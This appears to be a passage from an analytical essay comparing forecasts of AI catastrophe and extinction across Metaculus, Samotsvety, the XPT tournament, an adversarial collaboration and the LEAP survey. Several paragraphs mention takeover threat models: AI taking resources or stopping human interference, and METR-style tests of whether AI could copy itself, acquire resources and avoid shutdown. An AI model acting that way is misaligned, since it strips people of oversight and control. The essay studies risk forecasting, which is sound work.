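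This reply is convincing for 2100 but weaker for closer dates. The question about extinction five years after AGI is due to close in 2036, and many of its forecasters expect to be alive then and perhaps still care about their scores. The distortion should also be small for the catastrophe question, because a disaster that kills 10% of humanity leaves most forecasters alive to receive the penalty.

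Prediction markets offer a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction from AI is very likely, set up a market on Manifold that cancels before anyone can know the answer. Traders can profit from betting on extinction by selling after the price rises. In early 2025, the probability of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 was 13% in that market and 5% in an ordinary market on the same outcome. But Yudkowsky's market may attract people who agree with him, and Metaculus users don't stake real or play money that a long question could tie up.

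If the reply is right that nobody would cheat for points in 2100, then nobody would work hard for them either. Tamay concedes that there is no strong reason to expect these incentives to produce high-quality forecasts. Tamay also points out a bias in the other direction, because people worried about catastrophe are more likely to forecast on it and to keep their forecasts up to date.

### Why Samotsvety's number was ten times higher

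When Samotsvety published its 25% forecast for AI takeover in 2022, a reader pointed out that the Ragnarök series implied only 2–2.5%. The gap is partly because the lower figure was for near-extinction. But the Metaculus Prediction for AI catastrophe was only slightly higher, at 3.06% that June, about an eighth of Samotsvety's figure. A takeover that killed few people would not count in either Metaculus forecast, and nobody has published how much of Samotsvety's 25% comes from such takeovers.

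The choice of aggregate matters more. Samotsvety's 25% is about three times the chance of an AI catastrophe implied by the latest community prediction chain, but lower than the 31% derived from the questions on AGI's arrival. Estimates from Metaculus vary about twelvefold depending on which questions go into the calculation, so Metaculus users don't consistently put the risk ten times lower than Samotsvety does.

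Lifland attributed the shallow effort on Metaculus to its incentives, which reward users for forecasting on many questions. He also distrusted an aggregate that anyone could contribute to. Another forecaster supported his point about skill, noting that Lifland alone had scored about as well as the whole Metaculus community, even though he was also forecasting on many questions. A group of equally skilled forecasters working carefully should do better.

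The record-weighted forecast is the best evidence against the idea that careless newcomers were holding the number down. If they were, giving more weight to users with strong records should have raised it, but it went down. Even allowing for the extremising, that is hard to reconcile with the idea that better forecasters naturally arrive at 25%. The users with strong records may still have been careless about this question, since a good record doesn't show that someone has thought about AI.

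Extra reading can also push a forecast away from the truth. Carlsmith's report argues at length that the risk is substantial, and a group that studies it together will absorb its framing along with its evidence. Nobody has shown that this kind of reading improves forecasts of events eighty years away.

The contradictions between Metaculus questions are a fair reason to distrust any single question, but they are visible only because the site has so many overlapping ones. Samotsvety published five forecasts in 2022, so there were far fewer pairs that could conflict.

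## How the XPT spreads the risk, and how the others compare

The XPT asked the same people for the probability of the same AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so its published forecasts show how the risk is spread over time. Working this out from Samotsvety's figures requires assumptions about AGI, and on Metaculus it requires combining a chain of separate questions.

### How the tournament worked

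Over four stages, the 169 participants made their own forecasts, refined them in teams and wrote up their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good write-ups.

The organisers used "reciprocal scoring" to reward forecasts about 2050 and 2100 without waiting for the outcome. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would answer, and the closest predictions earned the best scores. This avoids a problem with Metaculus, where nobody will be alive to receive the points. But it rewards knowing what other participants think, so if they are all wrong about AI, the best scores go to whoever predicts their mistake. Hadshar mentions evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether that extends to questions about 2100.

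The medians come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

### Shares and annual rates

Every figure in the next table is derived from those medians.

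| | Share by 2030 | Share by 2050 | Annual rate, 2031–2050 | Annual rate, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.5% | 34% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 3% | 42% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.03% | 8% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.7% | 37% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

Both groups place most of the century's risk after 2050, mainly because that period is longer. If the annual risk were constant from autumn 2022, 36% to 38% of the century's risk would come by 2050, and three of the four shares are close to that. The superforecasters' catastrophe share is slightly lower because they expected almost no risk before 2030, even though their annual rate falls after 2050.

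In the superforecasters' extinction forecast, by contrast, the annual rate rises almost fivefold after 2050. Their probability of extinction is 4% of their probability of catastrophe by 2050 and 18% by 2100, while for experts the ratios are 22% and 25%. These ratios suggest that the rate rises because the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would almost always leave survivors, but a later one might not.

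These shares are ratios of medians, so they may not match any forecaster's view. The superforecasters' extinction share is especially sensitive to small changes in the medians. If their median for 2050 had been 0.1% instead of 0.03%, the share would have been 26% rather than 8%.

The participants who were best at predicting the others' answers placed the risk later still. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, about 25% of the catastrophe risk falls by 2050, and among the top fifth of AI experts, about 17% does. The expert figure comes from only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in scoring came from predicting one another, perhaps only because they had discussed forecasts together for years.

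The superforecasters saw nuclear war as a present danger but expected almost all of the risk from AI to come later. They gave a nuclear catastrophe a 0.5% chance by 2030 and a 4% chance by 2100, so an eighth of that risk falls before 2031, compared with one two-hundredth of the AI risk.

### Beside Metaculus and Samotsvety

The next table compares the XPT's median forecasts of catastrophe with the curve derived from Metaculus. The Samotsvety row shows the risk of AI takeover, again assuming that any takeover would immediately follow AGI and that the risk is the same whenever AGI arrives.

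| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Share by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 34% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 42% |
| Metaculus, 2025–26 (derived) | 2.7% | 6.6% | 8.8% | 75% |
| Samotsvety, 2022–23 (derived) | 10% | 19% | 25% | 78% |

Metaculus users and the XPT's experts forecast similar risks by 2050 but spread them differently over time. On the Metaculus curve, half of the century's risk falls before mid-2036 and only about two percentage points fall after 2050, compared with seven for the experts. The experts therefore have the higher total for the century, while Metaculus has about eight times their risk by 2030.

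Some of this difference must come from when the forecasts were made. The Metaculus readings are about three years newer, and AI advanced quickly in those years. In June 2022, the Metaculus Prediction was about 3%, not far from the superforecasters' 2.13% that autumn. Metaculus asks users to assume a catastrophe and then date it, which may also bring vivid near-term scenarios to mind.

If Samotsvety's members expected a twenty-year lag between AGI and takeover, 42% of the risk they forecast would come by 2050, the same share as for the XPT experts. The two groups could then agree about timing, but they would still disagree about the total risk.

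### Forecasts that assume AGI by 2070

The survey taken after the tournament allows a closer comparison, because it used nearly the same definition of AGI as Samotsvety and the same 2070 condition.

| If AGI arrives by 2070 | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe from AI, at any date | 38% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2200 | 3% |
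| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2200 | 7% |

Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters placed two thirds of their AI extinction risk up to 2200 after 2100, at least thirty years after AGI's arrival. The experts placed a seventh of theirs after 2100. Among those who answered the survey, the experts' unconditional forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters'. Assuming AGI by 2070, the gap narrowed to six times for extinction by 2100 and a little over twice for extinction by 2200.

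However, the conditional figures are hard to trust because the survey asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gives the tournament's forecasts for extinction from any cause by 2100, with no condition about AGI, as 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts across all fields. These are the same as the figures in the table. Most participants probably understood that the question was about AI, but if they took it literally, the condition about AGI did not raise their estimate of the risk.

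### What could explain the gap

Samotsvety's 38% and the superforecasters' 1% could differ because the two groups forecast different outcomes, expect AGI at different dates or disagree about how dangerous AGI is. Conditioning on AGI by 2070 removes most of the disagreement about dates, although AGI in 2030 leaves much more time for disaster before 2100 than AGI in 2069. The best evidence on the remaining difference is the adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. It brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI. The worried group is a reasonable stand-in for Samotsvety because its median forecast of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%.

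The gap between the worried group and the sceptics depended heavily on how the outcome was defined. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe was over 160 times the sceptics'. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics. The groups differed by less than a factor of five on a broad set of bad outcomes before 2100, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being.

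That last convergence shows less agreement than it appears to, because the groups worried about different outcomes within the set. The sceptics put 4% on people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state, while the worried group put 2% on it. For powerful AI deliberately causing extinction, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the worried group's was 12%. Takeovers that leave survivors also seem to account for little of the worried group's total. One member who took them seriously gave them 10%, on top of 55% for existential catastrophe.

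Differences over when powerful AI will arrive explain little of the gap between the two groups' risk forecasts. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median forecast was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected a longer lag between capability and power, because of a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and slow adoption. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group.

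The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous advanced AI would be. Worried participants thought that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to take resources from people or stop them interfering. Sceptics accepted that an AI could have harmful goals but saw no reason to think these much more likely than harmless ones, and they thought many things would have to go wrong in sequence to cause extinction. This disagreement won't be easy to settle by 2030. The best test the participants found was whether METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of worried and sceptical participants.

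The collaboration also covered the centuries after 2100. These are the medians for the broad set of bad outcomes:

| | Before 2100 | 2100–2200 | 2200–3023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 35% | 3% | 1% |
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% |

On these figures, about 90% of the worried group's risk over the next thousand years falls before 2100, compared with about 19% of the sceptics'. The sceptics' annual risk is highest in the twenty-second century, at roughly 0.14%, compared with 0.10% before it and 0.03% after. A forecast that ends in 2100 therefore leaves out the period they considered most dangerous. These calculations are rough, because the sceptics' three medians add up to almost 40%, while their median for avoiding all of these outcomes for a thousand years was 70%, which implies a risk of 30%.

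### Experts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, which used the XPT's definition of catastrophe. Respondents forecast the risk under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

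| Expert median for AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Share by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for both 2050 and 2100, so half of the risk by 2100 still falls before 2050. That share is higher than the roughly one third that a constant rate from mid-2026 would give, but well below Metaculus's three quarters. Under rapid progress, the annual rate is about 0.2% until 2050 and half that afterwards.

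In the rapid scenario, AI is as good as the best humans by 2030, but the experts still placed half of the century's risk more than twenty years after that. This is evidence against converting AGI dates directly into catastrophe dates, which is how the Samotsvety row above was derived. The delay makes sense if the experts were thinking of both the first system to escape control and dangers that persist once the technology exists, such as AI-assisted weapons.

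The medians for 2050 and 2100 that assume rapid progress are close to the unconditional forecasts the XPT's experts made in 2022. The two sets of forecasts came from different panels, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

LEAP also asked about much smaller disasters, and superforecasters were more pessimistic about these than experts. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. If such an event happens, both groups gave even odds that it comes by 2035. The superforecasters' low catastrophe numbers in the XPT therefore shouldn't be attributed to a belief that AI is harmless. They plausibly expect accidents and attacks that society survives and responds to. Some LEAP forecasters argued that early disasters would lead to protective rules before anything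 killed a tenth of humanity.

### Objections to the tournament

The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many XPT participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little. Lifland made a similar complaint about Metaculus. The adversarial collaboration is a fairly good answer to this objection. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet their median forecast rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. But the organisers had picked them for their low forecasts and well-argued reasons, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade.

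Readers of the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about what the stalemate meant. One argued that predicting a break with history requires a longer argument than predicting that history will continue. Another replied that an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records probably isn't strong enough. The second reader has a point about confidence, but the doubts about extending Samotsvety's short-range record to 2100 also apply to these forecasters.

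Anchoring is a more serious problem for the smallest numbers. One sceptic in the collaboration raised a forecast a hundredfold, to 0.0001%, and admitted to using "very little in the way of logic" in the final revision. Another doubled theirs because most people's forecasts were higher. The worried side may be anchored too. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other participants' long-range AI forecasts would be. The proponents' own forecasts were extreme for the long range but not for the short range, where events could soon prove them wrong.

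The choice of experts may have raised the expert medians. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. LEAP used a different sample of experts, and their 2% to 10% for 2100 suggests that the XPT's 12% was somewhat high.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration still gave very low forecasts after GPT-4 came out, but these eleven people were selected for their low forecasts, so they aren't representative of all 88 superforecasters.

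The participants underestimated AI progress on the tournament's short-range questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. They were furthest off on gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

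Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. The results therefore give little reason to prefer the experts' 12% to the superforecasters' 2.13%.

The superforecasters expected AI to advance too slowly, so they probably placed its dangers too late. Their estimate that 34% of the risk through 2100 falls by 2050 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Their estimate of the total risk may need only a modest correction, because even when they assumed AGI by 2070, their median forecast for extinction by 2100 was only 1%.
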